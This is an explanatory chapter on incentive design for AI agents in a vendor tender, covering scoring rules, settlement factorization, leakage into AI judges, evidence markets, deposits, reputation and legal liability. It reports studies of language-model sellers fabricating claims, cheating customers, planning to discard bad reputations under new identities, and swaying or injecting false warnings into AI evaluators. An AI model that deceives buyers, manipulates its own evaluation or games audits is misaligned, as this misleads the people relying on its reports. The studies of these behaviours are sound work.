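Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme for cases where a trusted evaluator can assess some of the plans. The organisation checks each report with probability $p$ and pays for agreement with the trusted assessment. Otherwise it pays a fixed fee. If careful work costs the reviewer $c$ and earns it $g$ more than careless work when the organisation checks, careful and honest work is the reviewer's best choice whatever the others do, as long as

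$$p\ge\frac{c}{g}.$$

If reading a file properly costs €5 and is worth €50 more in a check, the organisation has to check one report in ten.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, compared with the simple scheme. Their proof covers all the methods they knew of that work without prior knowledge of the probabilities. The peer payment gives reviewers a reason to stay with the group even when the group is reporting something useless, and the checks have to overcome that reason as well.

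Their result assumes that reviewers want to save effort and does not account for what they might gain from the decision. If a reviewer secretly works for C, the incentive to be honest must outweigh C's possible profit as well as the effort saved, so the organisation may have to check far more often or pay reviewers much more.

Checks expose an error that the reviewers share only if the evaluator doesn't make it too. The organisation could ask an experienced engineer to review one in ten of the migration plans. Another language model would be cheaper, but it might well make the same mistake as the reviewers.

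## Keeping agents from influencing their own evaluation

Because a language model costs much less than an engineer, the organisation might let one model read the three pitches, choose a vendor, decide afterwards whether the migration succeeded, and set the payment. Suppose C's agent writes in its pitch, "A few short outages in the first month are part of any successful migration." If the model still has this sentence in its input when it grades the work, it may count a migration with several outages as a success, and C's agent would have influenced the standard that determines C's pay.

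### Self-resolution

*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes a mechanism in which agents report in ordinary language and a single language model then chooses the outcome and sets everyone's payments. Honest reporting is in each agent's interest if two conditions hold. The model must represent the world accurately enough, and the agents' information must overlap so much that the other reports largely determine what any one agent could add. An agent that lies then contradicts the others and has little effect on the outcome.

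Such a mechanism can succeed where a prediction market fails. Suppose a migration works only if the old and new databases use the same text encoding, and each is equally likely to use either of two encodings. Three agents know the old database's encoding and three know the new one's. Each agent alone still puts the chance of success at 50%, so none has a reason to move the market price. A model that reads all six reports can work out the answer, and if one agent lies, the other two who know the same fact outvote it.

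The tender doesn't meet the second condition. Only C's agent has seen C's logs, so the model has no other reports to compare with the agent's figure.

### Settlement factorization

In *Beyond Self-Resolution* (July 2026), Della Penna splits the single model's job into four parts, a design called settlement factorization:

1. **Normalised advice.** Software turns each pitch into claim records. Two honest pitches with the same content must produce the same records, so an agent gains nothing by rewording.
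2. **A public decision record.** The organisation chooses a vendor and records its findings. It may use all the advice, including the winner's.
3. **A separate evaluation label for each adviser.** The label is the grade that determines the adviser's pay, such as "success" or "failure". The evaluator may use the decision record, other advisers' reports and outside evidence, but not the adviser's own report.
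4. **A written explanation.** The organisation generates it from the decision record and the supporting sources, so that it cannot turn into a second, conflicting verdict.

Giving one model separate prompts for "decide" and "evaluate" does not stop an adviser from influencing its own evaluation if the evaluator still receives the pitch, a summary the adviser wrote or a grading scheme the adviser can change. An adviser can also influence the evaluator through the decision record. If C's remark about outages is entered there as the definition of success, the evaluator will apply it without seeing the pitch. The organisation should therefore define success before it reads any pitches.

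A later forecast can supply the label instead of a test. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that may end at random after any forecast and pays most participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen the earlier forecasts and has information of its own, so its forecast can stand in for the truth. Della Penna adds that an adviser must not choose which later report serves as its reference, or write the summary that the later forecaster reads.

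### The cost of leakage

Complete separation is difficult because the software may fail to remove a telling sentence, or the evaluator may recognise a vendor's style. Leakage, written $\varepsilon$, measures an adviser's remaining influence on its own label. It is the largest difference between a grade's probability under the evaluator in use and its probability under a reference evaluator that the adviser cannot influence. For example, if the reference evaluator would pass C's work 60% of the time, and the evaluator in use has seen C's pitch and would pass it 70% of the time, the leakage is at least 0.1.

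Let $m$ be the least that an adviser would lose by reporting falsely if the reference evaluator set its pay. Let $D$ be the most it could gain outside the payment by swaying the decision, and $L$ the difference between the highest and lowest payments. Della Penna proves that honesty remains the adviser's best choice, provided that the others are honest, if

$$m>D+2L\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a consultancy's agent is paid between €0 and €10,000 to advise on the choice of vendor. Under the reference evaluator, a false report would cost it at least €3,000, but it could earn €1,000 in follow-up work by steering the organisation to a particular vendor. With a leakage of 0.05, the right-hand side is €1,000 + €1,000 = €2,000, so the agent earns more by reporting honestly. With a leakage of 0.15, it is €4,000, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to earn more. The two sides are equal at a leakage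 of 0.10.

The factor of 2 arises because leakage can both lower an honest adviser's pay and raise a dishonest one's. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, and the organisation pays €1 for a correct call and treats a forecast of exactly 50% as a call of "failure". Under a fair evaluator, either call earns €0.50 on average. If the evaluator is too generous and declares success 60% of the time, an adviser that honestly states 50% earns €0.40 on average and one that exaggerates earns €0.60. The leakage is 0.1 and the gap in average pay is €0.20. The exaggerating adviser benefits from the evaluator's existing bias without influencing the evaluator, so $\varepsilon$ includes fixed errors as well as influence.

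The condition is harder to meet if advisers can tell very small lies. Under the quadratic scoring rule, overstating a probability by $\delta$ lowers the adviser's expected score by only $\delta^2$, so $m$ is almost zero when reports are exact percentages. With a leakage of 0.005, the guarantee doesn't cover exaggerations of up to 10 percentage points, even if the adviser has no outside interest, since $0.1^2=2\times0.005$. The organisation can ask for broad categories instead, or accept that only larger lies are sure to lose the adviser money.

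### Higher stakes and random checks

Multiplying every payment by $c$ raises both $m$ and $L$ but leaves $D$ unchanged. The condition becomes

$$c\,(m-2L\varepsilon)>D .$$

Suppose the adviser is C's own agent, with a €20,000 profit at stake. If the other figures stay the same and the leakage is 0.05, the bracket is €2,000, so payments more than ten times as large would be enough, but they would vary by over €100,000. If the leakage is 0.15, the bracket is zero and no multiple is enough. With leakage above 0.15, larger payments can make things worse, because the profit from catering to a biased evaluator grows in proportion to the payment. Multiplying the payments also fails if $D$ grows with them, as it might for a vendor whose contract grows with the organisation's budget.

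Random checks reduce the leakage itself. If the organisation uses the reference evaluator with probability $p$, the leakage falls to $(1-p)\varepsilon$, so $p$ has to exceed

$$1-\frac{m-D}{2L\varepsilon}.$$

For the consultancy's agent, with a leakage of 0.15, the share of cases that need to be checked with the reference is one third. If the usual evaluator costs €10 per case and the reference costs €610, the average cost per case rises to just over €210. Checking one case in five would reduce the leakage only to 0.12, which is still too high for the guarantee.

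The adviser must not be able to affect its chance of being checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a model states how strongly each factor influenced its answer and an auditor tests those statements by changing the factors. A quadratic score makes honest reporting the model's best strategy if the probability of each audit is fixed in advance, but it may not if that probability depends on what the model reports. C's agent could exploit such a dependence by keeping its claims just below the level that triggers a check.

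### One record for many advisers

Suppose the organisation consults more and more agents about the two encodings, and pays them all according to its final answer and whether it proves right. Each agent has an 80% chance of being right about the fact it reports on, and a majority settles each fact. An agent can then affect its payment only when the others are evenly split, which becomes rarer as their number grows. With $k$ agents per fact (an odd number), each right with probability $q$, the reward for honesty is at most

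$$L\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\,[q(1-q)]^{(k-1)/2}.$$

Della Penna compares this with paying each agent €1 for matching the majority of the *other* agents who report on the same fact.

| Agents per fact | Reward for honesty, shared record (at most) | Reward for honesty, separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €0.32 | €0.36 |
| 11 | €0.03 | €0.58 |
| 21 | €0.002 | €0.60 |

These figures compare an honest agent with one that reports the opposite of what it finds, when payments range from €0 to €1. An agent that guesses loses half as much as one that reports the opposite. If finding out a fact costs an agent €5, the organisation with 21 agents per fact would need a gap of at least €4,900 between its highest and lowest payments with the shared record, but only about €17 with separate labels. Adding agents does less harm when an agent wants to sway the decision, because its chance of doing so also shrinks.

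Separate labels of this kind are a form of peer prediction and have the same weaknesses, shared errors and agents with a common owner.

Settlement factorization is a theory, and Della Penna reports no measurements of leakage in a working system.

### Evidence Markets

Hossain and colleagues take a different approach in *Evidence Markets*. Their traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market can settle on the evidence when no outcome will ever become known. It builds on the logarithmic market described earlier. The multiplier $b$, called liquidity, determines how much money is at stake when a trader moves the price. In an evidence market, good evidence lowers $b$. A trader that changes the forecast from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$ receives

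$$b_t\ln q_t-b_{t-1}\ln q_{t-1},$$

where each $q$ is the probability given to what actually happened.

Suppose the market puts B's chance of success at 50% and $b$ is €1,000. The hosting company's agent submits a log that lowers $b$ to €900 and leaves the forecast alone. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so multiplying them by a smaller $b$ gives a smaller loss, and the agent gains €69 whether or not B succeeds. If the market had already stood at 90%, the agent would have earned €33 on average for the same log. Agents therefore earn most for such evidence when the market is most uncertain. As in the ordinary market, the organisation can lose at most €693 in total.

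If a later event settles the market, traders do best by submitting all their evidence and their true forecast. Settling the market on the evidence traders submit is harder, because a trader can then change the result by withholding some of it.

Suppose the question is whether B's or C's software converts old databases better. Each piece of evidence is a test database, and the market closes after 100 of them. If B's software converts 90 correctly and C's converts 60, their scores are 0.9 and 0.6. The market then picks the winner at random, choosing option $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$, where $\theta_i$ is the option's score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores affect the choice.

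Hossain and colleagues prove that the organisation can make the gain from withholding evidence as small as it likes by setting a high enough temperature. They call this approximate incentive compatibility. The table applies their formula to a trader that holds 10 of the 100 tests, in a market that starts with $b$ at €1,000.

| Temperature | Chance that B wins the draw | Most the trader could gain by withholding |
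|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | No useful limit |
| 1 | 57% | €708 |
| 10 | 50.7% | €44 |
| 100 | 50.1% | €4 |

The guarantee only becomes useful when the draw is almost a coin toss. The true gains may be much smaller than these limits, so a lower temperature could be enough in practice. Hossain and colleagues also point out that the organisation can use the draw only to settle the bets and still hire the vendor with the better test results.

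The guarantee assumes that traders care only about what they earn in the market. C's agent would give up €4, or €708, if withholding the tests that C's software fails won C a €20,000 contract. The proof also assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not forge or alter it, and that evidence costs nothing to obtain.

### Challenging an AI verifier

In practice somebody has to keep out forged, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction for this, because the reviewers may hold bets of their own. They give the job to a language model, whose decisions traders can challenge:

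1. The model accepts or rejects a piece of evidence and gives its reasons.
2. During a limited period, traders bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering to stake money on it. The highest bidder wins, with the stakes set by a second-price auction.
3. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same model decides again with everything in front of it.
4. If the model changes its decision, the challenger recovers its stake and receives a small reward. Otherwise it loses the stake.

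A trader that wants only the reward has no reason to challenge a decision it believes is right, but C's agent might. If overturning a correct decision would win C its €20,000, a €1,000 stake is worth risking once the model has about a 5% chance of wrongly reversing the decision. The auction may even favour C's agent, since the trader with the most to gain can offer the largest stake. Hossain and colleagues propose upper and lower limits on stakes and concede that the model remains a central point of failure.

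Prediction markets that settle real bets have had similar trouble. Polymarket lets anyone post a deposit and propose an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it. Challenged outcomes go to a vote among people who have staked a digital token called UMA. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market from March 2025, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. The market settled on "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. The paper proposes that controlling a vote should require a stake at least as large as the possible gain from a wrong result, and that a trusted reviewer should be able to overrule the voters and confiscate their stakes. An evidence market could use such a reviewer so that the model doesn't decide appeals against its own judgments.

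Language models are fairly good at settling such questions when nobody is trying to mislead them. One system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84 to 85% of questions on politics and cryptocurrency, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on harder material, 259 disputed Polymarket markets, and found that the best model agreed with the final result in 89.6% of them. That figure measures agreement with the final result, so a model that correctly answered "no" in a case like the mineral deal would count as wrong.

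### Who could still tilt the answer

The two designs can be combined, for example by using an evidence market to produce the labels. They leave different people with influence.

| Who | Settlement factorization | Evidence Markets |
|---|---|---|
| The paid agent | Can sway its own grade through leakage | Can withhold evidence, or fill the market with tests that suit it |
| Its rivals | Can affect the grade if the evaluator reads their reports | Can submit unfavourable tests and challenge decisions |
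| An owner of several agents | Can use one agent's report to grade another | Can spread its evidence over several accounts |
| Whoever sets the rules | Decides which claims enter the record and what counts as success | Decides what counts as good evidence and when the market closes |
| The evaluating model | Can be biased in a way that advisers learn to exploit | Decides which evidence to admit, and hears the appeals |

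Influence from rivals does not count as leakage, because the definition covers only an adviser's own report, but it can still do damage. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge could inspect a migrated database. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but after receiving a false warning presented as an expert's, it marked the migration as failed and lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70. If the evaluator read A's report, A's agent could try to lower C's score in the same way.

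Evidence markets may also have a leakage problem when a later event settles the bets. In that case, Hossain and colleagues measure the quality of evidence by how far it moves a model's forecast, and the trader's pay depends on that measure. A plausible but misleading explanation would therefore earn money if it moved the forecast, although they expect a competent model to ignore worthless material. A trader might also be paid twice, once for moving the forecast up and again for moving it back.

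### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, the organisation could take one finished migration and have the evaluator grade it many times with C's pitch in its input and many times without, keeping the decision record, the test results and the other agents' reports fixed. If the evaluator passes the work 71% of the time with the pitch and 62% without, the estimated leakage for that pitch is 0.09.

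If the organisation has no trusted reference evaluator, it can replace C's pitch with one drawn at random from a set chosen in advance. The grades that the same evaluator then gives serve as the reference. Della Penna proves that the leakage measured against this reference is at most twice the leakage measured against the best possible one.

Part of any difference may be noise, so *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing AI judges, runs each unchanged case several times before altering anything. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends also comparing the results with those from harmless rewording, since any change to a text can change a model's answer. If harmless rewording also shifts C's grade, the organisation should still count that as leakage, because C's agent can try many wordings and keep the best. But the remedy would be a more stable evaluator, not a better filter for persuasion.

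Experiments with AI judges suggest that leakage can be large. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 29.7% when they also saw an ordinary explanation. This is a leakage of about 0.13, more than the limit in the consultancy example. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. On average, deliberately persuasive arguments had no larger effect than plain ones. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

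*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found no such effect in a test closer to the migration. Showing judges a coding agent's closing message made no detectable difference, on average, to how often they accepted failed code. The judges did accept more failed code from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. Part of an agent's influence may therefore come from work that looks right, and hiding the message would not remove that influence.

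An average effect of zero doesn't rule out a harmful pitch, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest effect any report can have. So the organisation should also test pitches that another model has optimised against its evaluator. One of Della Penna's proposed experiments keeps the facts the same and changes only their order and presentation. Sellers may already be learning to do this. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) found that product listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained more information that AI agents could use to choose between products. The increase was over 40% of the greatest possible.

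If several evaluators contribute to a grade, testing each one separately can miss leakage. Suppose two evaluators each pass half of all work whatever C's agent writes, but their verdicts always match if the agent was honest and always differ if it lied. Neither evaluator shows any leakage by itself, but C's agent would completely control a grade that depended on whether they agreed.

A practical number of tests can establish only a minimum for the leakage, so an upper limit has to come from how the evaluator is built. Differential privacy, a technique for hiding one person's data in a statistic, can provide one. If changing C's pitch can change the probability of any grade by a factor of at most 1.1, the leakage is at most $1-1/1.1$, or about 0.09. The usual method is to add random noise, but reversing some finished verdicts at random would not help an organisation that pays for agreement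 with the verdict, because it weakens the reward for honesty as much as it reduces the leakage. The noise has to affect only what the evaluator takes from the pitch, and the simplest way to do that is to withhold the pitch from the evaluator.

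## Reputation, audits, deposits and legal responsibility

Withholding C's pitch from the evaluator keeps C's agent from influencing its own grade. The agent will still lie about C's failure rate if C loses nothing when the organisation finds out.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a lie gains an agent $g$, the organisation detects it with probability $p$, and the agent then pays a penalty $F$. If the agent keeps its gain either way, lying loses money on average when

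$$pF>g .$$

Suppose a lie is worth 100 to an agent and an audit always recognises a lie. If the organisation audits 5% of claims, the penalty has to be above 2,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the most it can collect is a deposit of 500, it has to audit more than 20% of claims.

In the tender, C gains €20,000 by winning with a false failure rate. If C loses a €40,000 deposit when caught, the organisation would have to audit more than half of all winning claims to make lying unprofitable. If it audits before it signs the contract, C also loses the €20,000 when caught, and auditing just over a third is enough.

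Auditors make mistakes, so honest agents are sometimes penalized. Let $d$ be the chance that an audit exposes a false claim and $f$ the chance that it wrongly condemns a true one. If a fraction $p$ of claims is audited and the penalty is $F$, lying raises the expected penalty by $p(d-f)F$. To deter lying, this increase has to at least match the gain from a false claim. Suppose that gain is 100 and 5% of claims are audited. With $d=90\%$ and $f=2\%$, the penalty has to be about 2,270, and an honest agent loses about 2 per claim on average. With $d=60\%$ and $f=20\%$, the penalty has to be 5,000, and an honest agent loses an average of 50 per claim.

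Delay weakens a penalty too. If an agent values money a year away at 80% of its face value, a penalty due in a year must be 2,500 to deter it as much as an immediate penalty of 2,000. The agent may also repeat the lie in other tenders before the first penalty arrives. A fine of 2,000 deters a vendor that owns only 300 no more than a fine of 300 would. A deposit guarantees that the money is available, but it also ties up honest vendors' money.

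The organisation also has to keep auditing when it expects to find no lies. Suppose an audit costs it 1 and it keeps a deposit of 8 whenever it finds a lie. It profits from an audit only if it thinks the chance of a lie is above one in eight. Once the deposits have made everyone honest, it would save money by stopping the audits, but agents could then profit from lying again. It should therefore commit in advance to auditing a random share of claims.

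### Deposits in a simulated market

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a listing that promised high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the listing and receive the deposit. A lie earned the seller $2 more than an honest high-quality sale, so lying about a product with a deposit earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies. The buyers learned the true quality after each purchase, so they knew which challenges would succeed. The organisation has less information, because it can learn little about C's failure rate from one migration.

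Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Fraudulent sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fraud fell from 13% of sales to 3%. The incentives don't fully explain this drop, because the deposits were voluntary and the buyers bought everything on offer. A seller interested only in profit could have left the deposit off its false listings and kept the extra $2 each time. An organisation can remove this option by requiring a deposit from every vendor.

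In further runs, the experimenters sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. With deposits, fraudulent sales averaged 0 when the messages described rising platform fees, 1 when they described a debt crisis, and 8 when they described a price war, compared with 10 with ratings alone. The platform set all prices, so there was no real price war. Even without deposits, these runs had far fewer fraudulent sales than the 46 in the table, so the amount of fraud depends heavily on details of the set-up.

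### A reputation penalty based on complaints

A marketplace often cannot check whether a jacket is as waterproof as its seller says, but it can count complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based only on the number of complaints.

In the experiment, language models acted as merchants and wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings but only some of the product's true attributes. The fabrication rate was the share of the attributes a merchant added that the full product record did not support. When merchants were under competitive pressure and had been told to be honest, the rate was 63 to 80%, depending on the model. The researchers then tried six wordings of the instruction, and only a warning that lies would damage the merchant's reputation helped much. It worked only on GPT-4.1-mini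 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still had rates of 48% and 43% under the strongest pressure to win.

When language models acting as buyers had to choose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they chose the dishonest one at least 80% of the time.

In the simulation, some misled buyers complain and so do a few satisfied ones. The platform sees only the overall complaint rate

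$$D=p_{\text{det}}\,H+p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H)+\text{noise},$$

where $H$ is the harm done by fabrication, $p_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the chance that a satisfied buyer does. Each merchant has a reputation $r$ between 0 and 1, which appears as a star rating and affects its sales. The reputation recovers slowly by itself and falls each round by

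$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

The tolerance band $\tau$ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complained and $\tau$ was 7.5%, so a merchant with a complaint rate of 7% lost nothing.

The factor $1+\lambda r$ increases the penalty for merchants with a good reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted merchant less, so each lie produces fewer complaints. With their value of $\lambda=3.6$, a merchant with a complaint rate of 17.5% loses $0.46c$ if it has five stars and $0.28c$ if it has two and a half.

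A platform can estimate $\tau$ from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. Because the platform never sees which buyers were misled, it cannot estimate $\lambda$ from complaints and has to assume a value or pay for audits.

Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty. They kept 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints, 96% under three established reputation formulas, and 89% under the same penalty without its tolerance band. Total harm to buyers and honest merchants was lowest under the new penalty for all four models tested. A dishonest merchant that calculated perfectly could still fabricate as much as the band allowed, misleading about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

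The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote, and they became more honest only when a reflection step was added. Whenever a merchant's reputation fell in a round, software inserted a short note that told it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them, without mentioning honesty. When merchants also had a memory that preserved the lesson, the note lowered the fabrication rate by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length, inserted at the same moments, had no effect. Without the memory, merchants began to fabricate again as soon as their reputation recovered.

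A platform usually cannot insert notes into a seller's agent, and C has no reason to add one that would lose it contracts. A vendor that reviews its agent's results might teach it the same lesson, but only if lying loses the vendor sales. Even if merchants never change, the penalty still protects buyers by directing them away from low-rated merchants. How well it would do so with real customers is unknown, because the formula above generated all the complaints.

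### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

A car owner may not know whether a repair was necessary, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers.

Four sellers post prices for a cheap and an expensive treatment, and four customers each choose a seller or stay away. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away receives 1.6.

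A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Erlei and Meub compared three remedies:

- **Verifiability:** customers can see which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the matching price.
- **Reputation:** customers can recognise a seller they have dealt with before, but they learn nothing about how it treated others.
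- **Liability:** the seller has to solve the problem.

In theory, verifiability is enough to stop sellers from cheating. If a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it earns 1 on either and has no reason to cheat, so customers should look for a seller with equal profit margins. GPT-5.1 agents acting as customers looked for low prices instead, and sellers kept cheating them. The table shows how often, over 16 rounds, sellers chose the cheap treatment for a big problem. The last row comes from a 2011 experiment with people.

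| Sellers | Neither remedy | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |

Reputation had the larger effect on the first group of sellers, but that effect was modest, and there was none on the second group. Telling the sellers to care only about fairness cut this kind of cheating to less than 5%, though a vendor is unlikely to give its agent that goal.

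Without verifiability, reputation raised total income by 38% in the first group but lowered it by about a third in the second. These figures need caution because customers in some of the simulated markets probably had fewer big problems than average. If sellers give everyone the cheap treatment and half the problems are big, a market can achieve at most 32% of the possible gains from trade, but these markets achieved more than that even though nearly all sellers cheated.

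These results differ from those of Yang and colleagues mostly because the two markets had different rules. Reputation protected buyers in the complaint-based market, where everyone's complaints lowered a merchant's public rating and the simulation then automatically reduced its sales. In the credence market, it did little because each customer had to remember its own bad experiences and go elsewhere, and GPT-5.1 customers rarely did so. Both studies found that having a reputation system does not by itself make a language model honest.

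Liability was the most effective remedy. When customers and sellers met only once and no remedy applied, no customer approached a GPT-5.1 seller that had no stated goal, but under liability every customer did. Sellers still overcharged, which moved money from customers to sellers but left no problem unsolved. However, the simulation enforced liability perfectly, which no court can do.

The organisation can create its own liability rule by requiring the winning vendor to pay the full €1,000,000 if the migration fails. Each vendor then has to include its expected payment in its bid.

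| Vendor | Own cost | Expected payment for failure | Lowest bid that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90,000 | €20,000 | €110,000 |
| B | €70,000 | €60,000 | €130,000 |
| C | €50,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 |

In a second-price auction, A now wins and receives €130,000. This is also the organisation's total expected cost, because A covers any loss from failure. Without the guarantee, C won, at an expected cost of €220,000. The organisation doesn't have to ask anyone for a failure rate.

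The guarantee works only if the vendors can pay. If each could pay at most €100,000, C could bid €65,000, B €76,000 and A €92,000, and C would win again. An insurer could cover the rest, but it would need to know C's failure rate to set the premium. The vendor and the organisation may also disagree about who caused a failure.

### New identities, bought reviews and changed models

Reputation gives a vendor something to lose only while the vendor plans to stay. In the market with ratings described above, researchers questioned the sellers before the sellers acted. They found that all of the sellers planned to cheat in the final rounds and that about 63% intended to discard a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

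*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested the effect of such identities in a market where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. One deceptive owner controlled some of the sellers and replaced any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8. The owner took less than 5% of the revenue with three identities and 10 to 17% with nine. With nine, the number of bids also fell from about ten per round to six as buyers became wary. Honest sellers had almost perfect ratings and deceptive ones had ratings of 0.4 to 0.5, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently. When half the sellers were deceptive, instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating reduced the deceptive sellers' revenue by about 30%.

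A new identity has to cost more than a liar can earn with it. If each lie earns 100 and an identity lasts for five sales, the price has to be above 500. An honest newcomer would have to pay the same amount before its first sale. A refundable deposit of that size is cheaper, because the newcomer loses only the interest, which is 50 a year at 10%. Newcomers could instead start with a low rating and no deposit, but they would have to charge less until they had proved themselves. Mittal warns that reputation systems can entrench whoever arrived first. In the tender, the organisation can avoid much of the problem by registering companies and their owners instead of agents.

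Who can enforce such rules depends on the type of system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A tender belongs to the second group, so its rules can require deposits, but on the open internet there may be nobody to hold them.

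A seller can also buy its reputation. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a court in Hangzhou, China, ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for mass-producing fake product endorsements. A platform can accept reviews only from paying customers, but a seller can still buy its own product and review it, losing only the platform's commission. At a 10% commission, a fake review of a €100 product costs the seller €10. Raising the commission would deter this but also burden honest sellers, especially new ones with few sales to spread it over.

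Outside testers are harder to bribe if they have something to lose. Mittal suggests that they post a bond, which would go to a harmed customer if someone repeated the test and found that the tester had inflated the result. Mittal concedes that a provider and a tester can still profit from colluding until customers have seen enough results of their own.

A provider's good record may also come from a model it no longer uses. Under Mittal's proposal, a change of version would cancel the earlier evidence and require new tests. This penalises honest improvements, and a provider might not announce the change. Customers can check for unannounced changes by occasionally sending tasks with known answers, but small samples reveal little. If accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 20 tasks rises only from 1.6 to 3. In 200 tasks it rises from 16 to 30, which is much easier to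 notice, but running that many tests may cost more than a new provider earns.

### Who is responsible in law

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else. Software is not a legal person, so a court has to decide whether a company is responsible for what its software wrote. A false statement by C's agent can raise three legal questions.

| | What the court asks | What follows |
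|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Did a false statement lead the organisation to sign? | C may owe what the organisation lost by relying on it, usually only if C was careless or dishonest |
| Warranty | Did C promise in the contract that the statement was true? | C owes compensation for the broken promise, even if it took care |
| Agency | Did C authorise the software to make commitments, or make it appear so? | C may have to honour a promise, such as a discount |

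The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. According to another page of the website, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

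The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

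The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, so it did not have to decide whether software can be an agent in the legal sense. It is a small-claims tribunal, and other courts do not have to follow its decisions.

There is also no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person, according to Enyo Law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, said that existing English law can handle most harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects contracts to determine most disputes between businesses. A company is more likely to be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as speaking for it, adopts the statement, or publishes it without adequate oversight. Any carelessness may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system.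 The taskforce's statement is influential, but courts do not have to follow it.

Deceit is harder to prove, because the developer or user must have intended the false output, or not cared whether it was true, and must have intended someone to believe it. A vendor that trained its agent only to win contracts could deny that intention. But the organisation may not need to prove deceit. Under section 2(1) of England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement led the other side to sign a contract is liable for damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. C could hardly prove this about its claim of "1%" when its own job logs show 15%.

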